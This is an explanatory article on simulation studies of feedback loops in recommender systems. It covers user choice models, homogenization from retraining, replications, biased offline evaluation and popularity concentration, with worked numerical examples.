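# Simulation studies of feedback loops and preference amplification in recommender systems

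## How a recommendation loop is simulated

A recommender system shows each person a few items, such as videos, products or posts, from a catalogue too large to browse. It picks them using records of what people chose before. Those people were choosing from what an earlier version of the system had shown them, and their choices help train the next version, which creates a feedback loop. Researchers often study this loop by simulation. They replace the people with artificial users who follow written rules, let the users and the recommender act on each other for many steps, and measure what has changed. They want to know whether the loop makes people more alike, narrows what they see, strengthens what they already like, or rewards the system for changing them.

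What a platform shows affects what people do there. *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports a statement by Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, that engagement on the platform can drop by half on a chronological feed. Australia was then consulting on forcing platforms to offer such a feed, so the company has a stake in the figure. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures what people do and doesn't show whether their tastes changed.

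### From clicks to recommendations

Recommenders learn partly from explicit feedback, such as star ratings, but mostly from implicit feedback, such as clicks, purchases and viewing time. Implicit feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender from viewing records alone. They point out that someone who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it, that a purchase may be a gift, and that a viewer may be asleep in front of the set. Their model therefore separates the guess about preference from the confidence in that guess. It treats a watched show as liked and an unwatched one as not liked, with confidence 1 + αr, where r is the number of viewings. They found that α = 40 worked well, which gives one full viewing 41 times the weight of no viewing.

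Many simulations use matrix factorization to turn such records into recommendations. Picture a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, nearly all of it empty. The method fills the gaps by giving every user u a short vector of numbers p_u and every item i a vector q_i, and predicting the missing entry as their dot product:

r̂_ui = q_i · p_u

Suppose two numbers suffice, one for seriousness and one for action. A user at (1, −0.5) likes serious films and mildly dislikes action. A courtroom drama at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, a war film at (0.4, 1.0) scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the system recommends the drama. In practice nobody labels the dimensions. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe models with some 20 to 100 of them, which a program finds by minimizing

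Σ (r_ui − q_i · p_u)² + λ(‖q_i‖² + ‖p_u‖²)

over the known entries. The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second penalizes large numbers, which keeps the model from fitting noise.

The model needs a separate rule for blank entries. Google's course page *Matrix factorization* notes that if a table contains only clicks, every observed entry is a one, so a model that predicts one everywhere fits the data perfectly but recommends nothing useful. The usual fix is to treat blanks as zeros with a small weight. This is a problem for the feedback loop because an item that the system never showed to someone then counts as weak evidence that the person does not want it.

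Retraining means fitting the vectors again on the enlarged record, which includes clicks that earlier recommendations prompted. Treating those clicks as if they reflected only users' tastes is called algorithmic confounding. Chaney and colleagues simulated its effects in a study that many later models build on.

### Exposure, behaviour and preference

Exposure is what the system shows a user, behaviour is what the user chooses, and preference is what the user wants. A simulation may change any of them and hold the others fixed. For example, switching to a chronological feed immediately changes exposure and clicks, but may leave preferences unchanged.

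The terms "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" blur this distinction. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, use "filter bubble" only to mean that a system serves a limited selection of content, and "echo chamber" to mean that repeated exposure strengthens a user's interest or aversion. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, instead define a filter bubble as content that conforms to one person's preferences or beliefs, and an echo chamber as an environment that reinforces opinions or choices within a group. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, found that each filter-bubble simulation they reviewed had its own definition and metric.

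Jiang and colleagues' usage is the most practical for analyzing a model because it ties each term to a different variable. They define a filter bubble as a change in exposure and an echo chamber as a change in preference. A simulation whose users have fixed preferences can therefore produce a filter bubble but never an echo chamber.

### Why researchers simulate

The alternative to simulation is to experiment on real users, which platforms do constantly. In *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021), Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini of the travel site Booking.com regard such experiments as the gold standard for estimating what a new system does. They also note that a company can run only a few at once, that each may be expensive, and that experimenters can't set users' preferences. Outside researchers rarely get access. Lucherini and colleagues add that trying out possibly harmful systems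 on people is an ethical problem. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that the recommender also affects users in the control group indirectly, through the choices of people who receive its recommendations, so comparing the groups never fully isolates its effect.

Even with better access, researchers could not observe users' true preferences, which is the deepest problem. Records contain only behaviour, and Ekstrand (2021) points out in *Multiversal Simulacra* that many different underlying worlds could have produced the same records. In a simulation, the researcher specifies the preferences and can compare them with what the recommender infers. The researcher can also change an assumption and rerun the simulation. Ekstrand proposes using these reruns to test results, placing some trust in a result that holds across a range of plausible assumptions and treating it as tentative if a modest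 change shifts it.

A simulation's results depend heavily on its assumptions, and researchers disagree somewhat about how much it can reveal beyond them. Pappalardo and colleagues consider simulations poorly suited to uncovering unexpected outcomes, whereas Lucherini and colleagues value them for that purpose because interactions can produce effects that no one wrote into the model. Both can be right, since thousands of simple simulated users may produce a concentration of demand that surprises the model's creator, but they cannot become bored, for example, unless the model includes a rule for boredom.

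### The parts of a simulation

*Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) describes a run as a random draw that depends on its length, the user's starting history, the recommender, and the model of the user. The last of these is as much an input as the recommender is. In more detail, every simulation needs:

- items, with or without features such as topic;
- users, each with some representation of what they want;
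- a choice model, the rule by which a user picks among the items shown;
- preference dynamics, the rule by which seeing or consuming an item changes what the user wants (the rule may be "nothing changes");
- a recommender;
- a retraining schedule;
- an outcome measure.

The commonest choice model is softmax selection. If item i has utility V_i for the user, the user picks it with probability

P(i) = exp(V_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(V_j/τ)

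where the sum runs over the available items and τ sets how random the choice is. With two items of utility 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the user takes the better one 73% of the time. At τ = 0.2 the figure is above 99%, and at τ = 5 it is 55%, close to a coin toss.

Researchers build these simulations in different ways. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) built an environment called topics-dynamic, in which users come to like a topic more when it is recommended to them. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real purchase and listening records.

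| Part | Krauth and colleagues, topics-dynamic | Barlacchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,700, each in one topic | 1,448 from Amazon data; 9,254 artists from Last.fm |
| Users | 1,000, each with a liking for every topic | 1,021 shoppers; 366 listeners |
| Choice model | None: the user consumes the recommended item and rates it | With probability η, a pick from a list of 20 recommendations; otherwise a softmax pick from items the user already knows of |
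| Preference dynamics | The topic shown gains a; each of the other K − 1 topics loses a/(K − 1) | No separate rule: past consumption and item popularity feed the utilities behind independent picks |
| Recommender | Eleven, compared | Eight, compared |
| Retraining | After every step | Monthly, for 24 simulated months |
| Outcome measure | Average rating of recommended items; prediction error | Gini coefficients; Jaccard index |

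Krauth and colleagues also included boredom, which lowers a user's rating when the user has seen the same topic too often in recent steps. Their companion environment, topics-static, has neither boredom nor preference change, so the same recommender can be tested with and without these effects. The recommender's influence is harder to isolate in the model of Barlacchi and colleagues, because it affects even the choices that users supposedly make on their own. Those choices depend partly on an item's popularity, which depends partly on past recommendations.

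Of the 15 simulation studies that Lucherini and colleagues reviewed, 12 used custom code, which makes it hard to know whether results differ because of the theory or the programming. Several toolkits now offer ready-made parts. Google's *RecSim* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2019) is a platform for testing recommenders that learn from long sequences of interaction. It has separate, replaceable modules for how users choose and how consumption changes them, and its successor, *RecSim NG* (2021), extends the range of user models. T-RECS, a Python package by Lucherini and colleagues, stores true and predicted preferences separately. RecLab, by Krauth and colleagues, is built for comparing many recommenders. The newer SMORES lets users switch between competing recommenders. Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026) used it in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* to study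 what happens to people's data when they switch.

Most of these toolkits support agent-based models, which simulate many artificial users step by step and measure the results. Lucherini and colleagues illustrate the appeal of such models with a traffic jam, which can travel backwards while every car in it drives forwards. A dynamical-systems model instead represents the loop as a few update equations, from which researchers derive its long-run behaviour. For example, if a user's interest grows by a tenth at every step (μ_{t+1} = 1.1μ_t), one can tell without a simulation that a positive interest will grow without limit. A derived result holds for every starting point that meets its conditions, not just the cases someone has simulated. But solvable equations usually describe very few users, often just one. Jiang and colleagues proved results for a single user's interest and then simulated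 five recommenders.

### Measuring the outcome

The Jaccard index measures how far two users' consumption overlaps. It divides the number of items that both consumed by the number that at least one of them consumed:

J(u, v) = |I_u ∩ I_v| / |I_u ∪ I_v|

If one user has consumed items 1, 2 and 3 and another has consumed items 2, 3 and 4, they share two of the four distinct items, so their Jaccard index J is 0.5. Researchers average J over pairs of users. A high average does not by itself show homogenization, because two jazz lovers will consume some of the same items under any system. Researchers also need to know how much overlap users' preferences alone would have produced.

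The Gini coefficient, borrowed from the study of income inequality, measures how unevenly consumption spreads over items. With w_i the number of times that item i was consumed, d the number of items and w̄ the average count,

G = Σ_i Σ_j |w_i − w_j| / (2d²w̄)

G is 0 when all counts are equal. For two items with counts 3 and 1, the differences add up to 4, the denominator is 2 × 4 × 2 = 16, and G = 0.25. G depends a good deal on which items are counted. For individual users, Barlacchi and colleagues include only items that the user has consumed at least once. A shopper who buys only coffee, a hundred times, therefore scores 0, as does one who buys a hundred different things once each.

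Entropy tells these two shoppers apart. With p_i the share of consumption that goes to item i,

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

The coffee buyer's entropy is 0 bits and the other shopper's is 6.6 bits. The counts 3 and 1 from the Gini example give shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so H = 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split.

These three measures describe behaviour, or exposure if they count items shown instead of items consumed. To measure preferences, simulators often use the length of the preference vector, ‖p‖ = √(Σ p_k²). A user who moves from (0.6, −0.8) to (1.2, −1.6) has the same likes and dislikes at twice the strength, which is preference amplification, and the length goes from 1 to 2. Length doesn't measure changes of direction. A user who moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has swapped one taste for another, but the length is still 1. Jiang and colleagues therefore measure the distance from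 the starting point, ‖μ_t − μ_0‖, which is 1.41 in this case.

### A two-item loop by hand

In a simple example, one user has an interest of 0.5 in each of two items, A and B. At every step, the recommender shows the item with more recorded clicks, then updates the record. The record starts with one stray click on A. The user follows the choice model of Jiang and colleagues, in which a user with interest μ clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). This is softmax selection between the item and doing nothing. At μ = 0.5, the probability of a click is 62%.

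In the first run, the user's preferences are fixed. In the second, they follow Jiang and colleagues' update rule, in which a click adds δ to the user's interest in the item shown and a non-click subtracts δ. Here δ is 0.5, fifty times the largest value in their experiments, so that the effect is visible within three steps. The user in this example clicks every time.

| Step | Item shown | Clicks on record (A, B) | Interest (A, B), fixed | Interest (A, B), moving | Vector length, moving |
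|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | A | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 2 | A | 3, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.58 |
| 3 | A | 4, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0, 0.5 | 2.06 |

The fixed run produces a filter bubble but no echo chamber, because the user never sees B but still likes it as much as A. The filter bubble does not depend on the clicks. If the user had ignored A three times, the record would have stayed at 1 to 0 and the recommender would still have shown A each time.

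In the moving run, exposure is the same, but the user's interest in A has quadrupled, and the chance of a further click has risen from 62% to 88%. Three clicks in a row were also more likely from the start, at 37% compared with 24% in the fixed run. If the user had ignored A each time, their interest in it would have fallen to −1.0, and the recommender would have kept showing A to someone who now disliked it.

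The click records of the two runs are identical, so a researcher with only the logs could not tell the users apart. A recommender that picked A or B at random would stop exposure from narrowing in both runs, but the second user's interests would keep changing, because the ±0.5 rule applies to whichever item is shown.

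## Retraining on recommended data makes users more alike

In the first run of the two-item example, a user whose tastes never changed ended up seeing only one item. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated a community of 100 users whose tastes also stayed fixed while the recommender repeatedly retrained on their choices. They found that the users' consumption became more alike than their tastes warranted, without a matching gain in utility. Since preferences are fixed, the result can only come from the recommender, the choice model or the way of measuring, and all three matter.

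### How the simulated users choose

Each user u gets a utility V_ui from item i, a number between 0 and 1 for how much consuming the item is worth to that user. It has two parts:

V_ui = P_ui + Q_ui

P is the part the user can judge in advance, for example from a title or a trailer. Q is the part the user discovers only by consuming the item. The recommender has access to neither part. Chaney and colleagues include Q because users who could judge everything in advance would not need recommendations, but they set P to average 98% of V.

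V is a dot product, as in the matrix factorization example, but with 20 fixed attributes and a little noise. Some tastes are common in the community and others are rare. Each item has non-negligible values for only a few attributes, so most items are worth little to most users.

At every step, each user consumes exactly one item, and never the same item twice. The user takes the item with the highest value of

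n^(−0.8) · P_ui

where n is the item's place in the recommended list. Unlike softmax selection, this rule involves no chance. The first factor represents position bias, people's tendency to click on what comes first, and the exponent approximates click rates that other researchers had observed.

The factor is 1 for first place, 0.57 for second and 0.16 for tenth. An item in tenth place beats the first only if its known utility is more than 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3 times as high. The required ratio is 1.7 for second place and 40 for hundredth. If the first item has a known utility of 0.1, a tenth item with a known utility of 0.6 does not beat it, because 0.6 × 0.158 = 0.095. If the first item's known utility is above about 0.16, no item in tenth place can beat it, because utility never exceeds 1.

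### Six recommenders and two training schedules

Chaney and colleagues compared four working recommenders with two yardsticks:

- popularity, which gives everyone the same list, ordered by total consumption;
- content filtering, which has the items' attributes and estimates each user's weights from past choices;
- matrix factorization, which estimates both from past choices;
- social filtering, which recommends what a user's contacts consumed, the contacts being people with similar tastes;
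- random, which shuffles the items;
- ideal, which ranks items by the user's true utility.

Ten new items arrive at every step. During a start-up phase, users see only the newest items, in random order. Under single training, this phase lasts 50 steps, the recommender trains once, and 50 more steps follow. Under repeated training, the start-up phase lasts ten steps, and the recommender then retrains at each of the remaining 90 steps on all the data so far. New items continue to appear at random places in the lists, to represent items that users find in other ways. The published results are averages over ten randomly generated worlds.

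The paper also gives the length of each simulation as 1,000 intervals, but both schedules add up to 100. The 1,000 may be the number of items, entered by mistake, since adding ten new items in each of 100 intervals produces 1,000 items. Lucherini and colleagues used 100 intervals and 1,000 items when they rebuilt the study.

### Homogenization beyond the ideal

Chaney and colleagues measure homogenization by pairing each user with the user the recommender represents as most similar. They compute the Jaccard index of the items the two have consumed, then subtract the index the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender. A positive result means the pair's consumption overlaps more than it would have with the best possible recommendations.

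After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, it rose above the ideal level under all four working recommenders and kept growing as training continued. It did not rise above the ideal level under the random recommender.

The popularity recommender shows this process most clearly. During start-up, some item gains a lead partly by luck, because it was near the top of several random lists. Training then puts it first on all 100 lists, where users choose it over the second item unless the second is at least 1.7 times as good for them. Many users take it, so its count grows and the next training keeps it high. Since nobody consumes an item twice, each user then moves on to the next item on the same list. Matrix factorization has a similar effect within groups, because users with similar estimated vectors receive similar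 lists.

However, the two schedules differ in more than the number of trainings. The recommender that trains once learns from 50 steps of choices from random lists, while the one that retrains starts with ten. The recommender that trains once also recommends only items from the start-up phase, and users gradually use up the good ones. Part of the gap between the schedules may therefore come from having less early data or from running out of good items. Varying the retraining interval while keeping the start-up phase the same length would separate these explanations.

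Under every algorithm, users who got less utility than the ideal recommender would have given them tended to show more homogenization. Chaney and colleagues suggest that these users have minority tastes, which a model with few dimensions describes badly. This correlation doesn't establish that homogenization caused the loss of utility, because a recommender that models a user's tastes badly would produce both.

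Homogenization also differs from concentration on popular items. Matrix factorization and content filtering made users alike to a similar degree, but matrix factorization produced a higher Gini coefficient of consumption. The two effects can differ because users can resemble their neighbours while different groups of neighbours consume different items, which keeps total consumption fairly even.

### A replication and a change of one line

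Lucherini and colleagues rebuilt the simulation in T-RECS from the published description, without the original code. They ran 400 trials for each recommender instead of ten and used a different version of matrix factorization. As in the original, homogenization was much greater with repeated training, and the random recommender stayed close to the ideal. The single-training results differed slightly. Under some recommenders, homogenization kept rising more slowly after training, whereas in the original it returned to the ideal level.

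The replication by Lucherini and colleagues is not fully independent of the original study. The original description left several details open, such as whether a new item stays in a user's list after its first appearance, so they tried many specifications and kept the one whose results came closest to the original. They also compared only the homogenization results, not the findings on utility and the Gini coefficient.

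In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) report that they at first mistakenly paired users by their true preferences instead of by the recommender's estimates. The two versions differ by one line of code out of hundreds, but the mistaken one reversed the original conclusion. In it, matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized users less than the ideal recommender did.

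In a simple example, Ann and Ben like jazz, Cat and Dan like folk, and a flawed recommender treats Ann as similar to Cat and Ben as similar to Dan.

| User | Taste | Consumes under the ideal recommender | Consumes under the flawed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Jazz | Jazz 1, 2, 3 | Jazz 1, 2; Folk 1 |
| Ben | Jazz | Jazz 1, 2, 3 | Jazz 3; Folk 2, 3 |
| Cat | Folk | Folk 1, 2, 3 | Jazz 1, 2; Folk 1 |
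| Dan | Folk | Folk 1, 2, 3 | Jazz 3; Folk 2, 3 |

The same behaviour counts as extreme homogenization, extreme divergence or neither, depending on how users are paired. Pairing by the recommender's estimates compares Ann with Cat, whose Jaccard index is 0 under the ideal recommender and 1 under the flawed one, a change of +1. Pairing by true taste compares Ann with Ben, whose index falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. Averaged over all six possible pairs, the index is 1/3 under both recommenders, so the change is zero.

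Winecoff and colleagues consider both ways of pairing users reasonable. The original pairing tests whether a recommender treats people as more alike than they are, while pairing by taste tests whether it brings like-minded people to the same items. Averaging over random pairs is a better test of the broader claim that retraining makes a whole population more alike, and Chaney and colleagues did this too. With random pairs, all four working recommenders still made users more alike than the ideal recommender did. The effect was largest for popularity, smaller and about equal for matrix factorization and social filtering, and smallest for content filtering. The objection about pairing doesn't affect this result, so it is the study's firmest finding, although neither follow-up paper reports repeating it.

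Other simulations offer some support. Winecoff and colleagues cite a model by Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar, with quite different assumptions, in which recommendations also increased the overlap between users. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues found that simulated shoppers' purchases grew more similar over time under some recommenders but not all.

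### Position bias, forced choice and the 98%

The result requires position bias. If the factor n^(−0.8) were 1 for every position, each user would choose the item with the highest known utility wherever it appeared in the list. Under repeated training, all six recommenders would then lead to nearly the same choices, and the excess over the ideal would disappear. Chaney and colleagues say their results held for other forms of the factor, which they do not list, but those forms must still have penalized low positions.

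The 98% figure does not by itself affect users' choices, because multiplying every item's utility by 0.98, or by 0.5, leaves the items in the same order. Users can be misled only if the known share varies from item to item, and in the published settings its standard deviation is at most about a third of a percentage point. These users therefore judge items almost perfectly. They lose utility because good items are too far down the list, and hardly ever because they mistake a bad item for a good one. If the known share varied widely, a good recommender could help users more, but users would also make more mistakes for the next model to learn from. The published simulations do not show which effect would be larger.

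Because every user must take one item per step, a user whose list contains nothing worthwhile still takes something, and that choice enters the training data as a sign of interest. Users' choices also overlap at the start because 100 users must choose among only ten items. Subtracting the overlap under the ideal recommender removes much of this effect, since its users face the same shortage. Chaney and colleagues note that it would be easy to add a minimum score below which users take nothing, and they expect that differences in activity would not substantially change the results. But a minimum would keep the lowest-scoring choices out of the training data. Users with rare tastes might then consume less instead of consuming what everyone else does. They would still be worse off, but this would not count as homogenization.

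Chaney, who co-wrote the study, returned to these issues in *Recommendation System Simulations* (2021), warning that simple changes in assumptions may drastically alter results and suggesting that a satisficing rule is perhaps the best choice model for such simulations. Under that rule, a user goes down the list and takes the first item that is good enough. Position still matters, since the user never sees anything below that item, but users no longer choose an unacceptable item just because it is at the top. The threshold must also be set carefully, because users take almost anything if it is too low and almost nothing if it is too high.

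Chaney also argues that a simulation without other routes to items, such as search or friends, will greatly exaggerate a recommender's influence. She cites an observational estimate that at least 75% of product browsing on Amazon would probably happen without recommendations. The original model's random new items substitute for such routes more crudely than the independent choices in Barlacchi and colleagues' model. Chaney also doubts the ideal recommender, because no company could deploy one. It is still useful for defining how much overlap tastes alone would produce, but a company can't use it to judge which of its available systems would do the least harm.

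Real behaviour gives only limited guidance on which choice rule to use. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, compared 14 choice rules with the records of 2,461 users of the film site MovieLens. They simulated 24 periods of 30 days under five recommenders, then checked how closely each simulated user's mix of film genres matched the real one. Under the rule that matched best on average, the chance of picking an item fell by a factor of four with each place down the list. But under one standard recommender, that rule was the best match for only 25.8% of users.

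The averages were also close together. Under that recommender, the best rule scored 0.871, where 1 is a perfect match. Picking two listed items at random scored 0.850, and always taking the top two, the most extreme form of position bias, scored 0.852. The best rule may have led because it makes so few choices. Taken at face value, its formula produces about one choice every three months, compared with about two a month for the real users, so it barely changes each user's initial genre mix. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the conclusion of Ungruh and colleagues, that no single rule fits everyone, than for any particular strength of position bias.

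Chaney and colleagues also assume that new items arrive regardless of what people consume. Lucherini and colleagues dropped this assumption in an extension where creators shift their output towards whatever users chose in the previous step. Over 500 steps, each creator's range narrowed under every recommender, even the random one, and narrowed most under popularity and social filtering. The average distance between the items that two users consumed rose above the ideal level. Lucherini and colleagues read this as homogenization, but a greater distance would ordinarily mean that users had grown apart, so the effect on users is harder to interpret than the effect on creators.

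### Judging new recommenders by old data

Algorithmic confounding also affects how researchers compare recommenders. The usual offline test hides part of a set of records, trains each model on the rest, and checks how highly the model ranks the hidden items. This partly measures how closely a model resembles the system that was in use when the records were collected. If that system showed everyone blockbusters, the hidden choices will be mostly blockbusters, and a new model that favours blockbusters will score well. A model that puts an obscure documentary first for someone who would love it gets no credit, because the old system never showed that person the documentary and so they never chose it.

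Chaney and colleagues conclude that researchers can overstate a method's performance, deliberately or not, through their choice of data. Their example is MovieLens, whose public datasets are a standard benchmark. MovieLens makes its own recommendations with collaborative filtering, the family of methods that includes matrix factorization, so they expect such methods to do better on its data. They argue for this but do not test it experimentally. Later work has examined both MovieLens and the general problem.

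*Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes how MovieLens has collected ratings since late 2014. A new user first divides points among groups of films, then rates at least 15 films from a small pool of mostly well-known ones. After that, the site serves page after page of films to rate, by default using a collaborative filtering method. Nearly half the users in the paper's sample entered all their ratings within a single day, from memory. The order of the ratings therefore depends more on the order in which the site listed the films than on when people watched them.

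Fan and colleagues then shuffled the order of the training data for three models that predict a user's next rating from the sequence of earlier ones. The models' hit rates, the share of cases in which the right film was among the top ten, fell by 42% to 52%. Much of their accuracy had apparently come from reconstructing the order in which the site listed films. The dataset does not record which films each user saw listed, so Fan and colleagues inferred this from the films that users rated. Their explanation is also relevant to the benchmark of Ungruh and colleagues, which treats MovieLens viewing records from 2008 to 2010 as natural, although the site then ordered films strictly by predicted preference.

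A more direct test needs ratings of randomly chosen items, which no recommender has influenced. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) used a Yahoo! music dataset in which 5,400 users each rated ten random songs. It compared many models on these ratings and on ordinary hidden data. The table gives the scores of two of them, Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR), which learns to rank chosen items above others, and ordinary matrix factorization. A higher score means the model ranked liked songs nearer the top.

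| Test data | BPR | Matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden ratings | 0.270 | 0.266 |
| Hidden ratings of the five most-rated songs | 0.622 | 0.330 |
| Hidden ratings of the other 995 songs | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| Ratings of random songs | 0.169 | 0.172 |

BPR scores higher than matrix factorization on the ordinary test, but only because of five songs that account for 8% of the ratings. Matrix factorization does better on the other songs and on the random songs. On MovieLens, four films were enough to reverse the ranking of two other models, though that dataset has no random ratings with which to check which ranking is right.

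The differences between these pairs are small, so the agreement between the ordinary test and the random ratings across all 104 models is more informative. Jadidinejad and colleagues measured it with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On the Yahoo! data, τ was 0.62, so the two tests disagreed about roughly one pair of models in five. On a smaller dataset of coat shoppers, τ was 0.20, and the tests disagreed about roughly two pairs in five.

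These figures show that ordinary test data can mislead, but they don't establish that the recommender is the cause. Jadidinejad and colleagues used each item's number of ratings to estimate how often the old system had shown it, which cannot distinguish songs that were popular because the system promoted them from songs that people sought out. In the coat data, the shoppers had selected the non-random items themselves, so at least part of the bias there comes from their own choices. Not all the evidence counts against offline tests, since Krauth and colleagues describe their simulation results as encouraging for current evaluation practice.

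## Individual variety and concentration on popular items

Homogenization means that users' consumption becomes more alike, which can happen whether each user's own consumption becomes more or less varied. A recommender can lead every user to items they had never tried and still concentrate total demand if it leads most of them to the same ones. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox.

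In a simple example, five shoppers each buy the same drink four times. A recommender then suggests to each shopper the bestselling drink they have not yet bought, choosing tea if there is a tie. Each shopper follows the suggestion for two of the next four purchases.

| Shopper | First four purchases | Next four purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Two coffee buyers, each | 4 coffee | 2 coffee, 2 tea |
| Tea buyer | 4 tea | 2 tea, 2 coffee |
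| Juice buyer | 4 juice | 2 juice, 2 coffee |
| Cocoa buyer | 4 cocoa | 2 cocoa, 2 coffee |
| Total sales (coffee, tea, juice, cocoa) | 8, 4, 4, 4 | 10, 6, 2, 2 |
| Gini coefficient of total sales | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Every shopper now buys two drinks instead of one, but coffee and tea make up 80% of sales instead of 60%. Different recommendations could have spread sales more evenly. Suppose the recommender had suggested juice to the tea buyer, cocoa to the juice buyer, tea to the cocoa buyer and one coffee buyer, and juice to the other coffee buyer. Each shopper would still buy two drinks, but the Gini coefficient would fall to 0.10.

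### How a recommender can create a hit

Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2009, asked whether recommenders steer people towards niche products or towards hits. They began with a market of two products, W and B. Left alone, each consumer buys W with probability p. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more so far, and the consumer accepts with probability r. The chance that the next consumer buys W is therefore

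p(1 − r) + r if W leads, and p(1 − r) if B leads.

With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, these chances are 85% and 35%. If W is ahead, it takes 85% of new sales and tends to stay ahead. If B gets ahead through a few early purchases, W takes only 35% of new sales, so B can keep its lead even though most consumers would choose W on their own. In the long run, W wins about 73% of the time and B about 27%. A win for B leaves the market slightly less concentrated than the original 70–30 split, but average concentration rises, as it does for most values of p and r.

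All consumers in this market have the same tastes. To let tastes differ, Fleder and Hosanagar simulated 50 consumers and 50 products as points on a map. Consumers prefer nearby products, and neither consumers nor products move. Each consumer knows only a few products, mostly near the centre of the map, and uses a softmax rule to choose one of them or buy nothing. A recommendation makes a product permanently known to the consumer and temporarily raises its utility by δ.

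They compared two main recommenders. The basic one finds the customers with the most similar purchases and recommends what that group bought most. The discounting one divides each product's sales within the group by its total sales and recommends the product with the highest share. It would choose a product with 10 of its 12 sales in the group over one with 20 of its 100, whereas the basic recommender would choose the second. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs with δ = 5, each with 50 steps before recommendations began and 50 after.

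| | Before recommendations | Basic recommender | Discounting recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products known per person | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products bought per person | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

Only the discounting recommender produces the paradox in what people buy. With the basic recommender, people know more products but buy fewer different ones. The increase in known products follows partly from the assumption that nobody forgets a recommendation. The discounting recommender increases variety only slightly, and its users still buy fewer than two different products in 50 steps.

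Concentration depends on the choice model as well as the recommender. When δ = 0, meaning that recommendations inform people without otherwise influencing them, the basic recommender raised the Gini coefficient by only 1.4%, and the discounting recommender lowered it by 1.4%. Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated consumers who tire of what they have recently bought. When this effect was strong, the discounting recommender lowered the Gini coefficient by 0.03, while the basic one still raised it by 0.05.

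The effect on concentration also depends on the baseline. Both recommenders reduced concentration compared with a list of the five bestselling products, which produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85.

### Popularity bias over repeated training

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to recommend a few popular items often and leave out most others. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues simulated how this bias develops as a recommender is retrained. They started with a million MovieLens ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender and simulated each user's pick from its list, with films nearer the top more likely to be picked. They then generated a rating for the chosen film and added it to the data.

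They also give a short derivation of why the bias should grow. Suppose the record contains 900 ratings of films whose average popularity is 100, and recommendations add 100 ratings of films whose average popularity is 120. The new average is (900 × 100 + 100 × 120)/1,000 = 102. In general, if K new ratings join |D| old ones and the new films are more popular by θ, the average rises by

Kθ / (|D| + K)

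The next model then learns from more popular films and recommends still more popular ones, as long as θ stays positive. The derivation assumes that θ stays positive, so the simulation is needed to test whether recommendations do shift towards more popular films.

BPR, a plain popularity list and a method based on similar users' ratings went through this cycle. For all three algorithms, the average popularity of the recommended items rose, and the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone fell. The effect was strongest for BPR, even though it started with relatively wide coverage.

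Users' recorded tastes, measured as their mix of film genres, also shifted from their starting point. Men had supplied 75% of the original ratings, and women's records changed more than men's, moving towards the mix of the whole population. Mansoury and colleagues point out that the system's representation of users changed, not the users' intrinsic preferences.

The simulation provides little evidence about individual variety, because that half of the paradox is built into its design. A chosen film enters a user's record only if it is not already there, so the number of different films on each record can only grow.

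### The diversity paradox in purchase and listening records

The 2026 study by Barlacchi and colleagues allows repeat consumption, so individual variety can rise or fall. On each simulated day, the active users are those who bought or listened to something on the corresponding real day. Each user fills a basket with as many items as they actually consumed that day.

For every item in the basket, the user follows the recommender with probability η, the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. A user who follows the recommender picks from a list of 20 items, with probability proportional to each item's recommender score. A user who chooses independently picks from a candidate set in which 40% of the items are generally popular, 40% are the user's own past favourites, and 20% are random items new to the user. The study compares adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

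The recommender first trains on four months of real data, with two more months for tuning and testing. It then retrains at the end of each of 24 simulated months. After the first year, it trains only on the latest twelve months and the initial data, to save computation. Barlacchi and colleagues ran every configuration five times.

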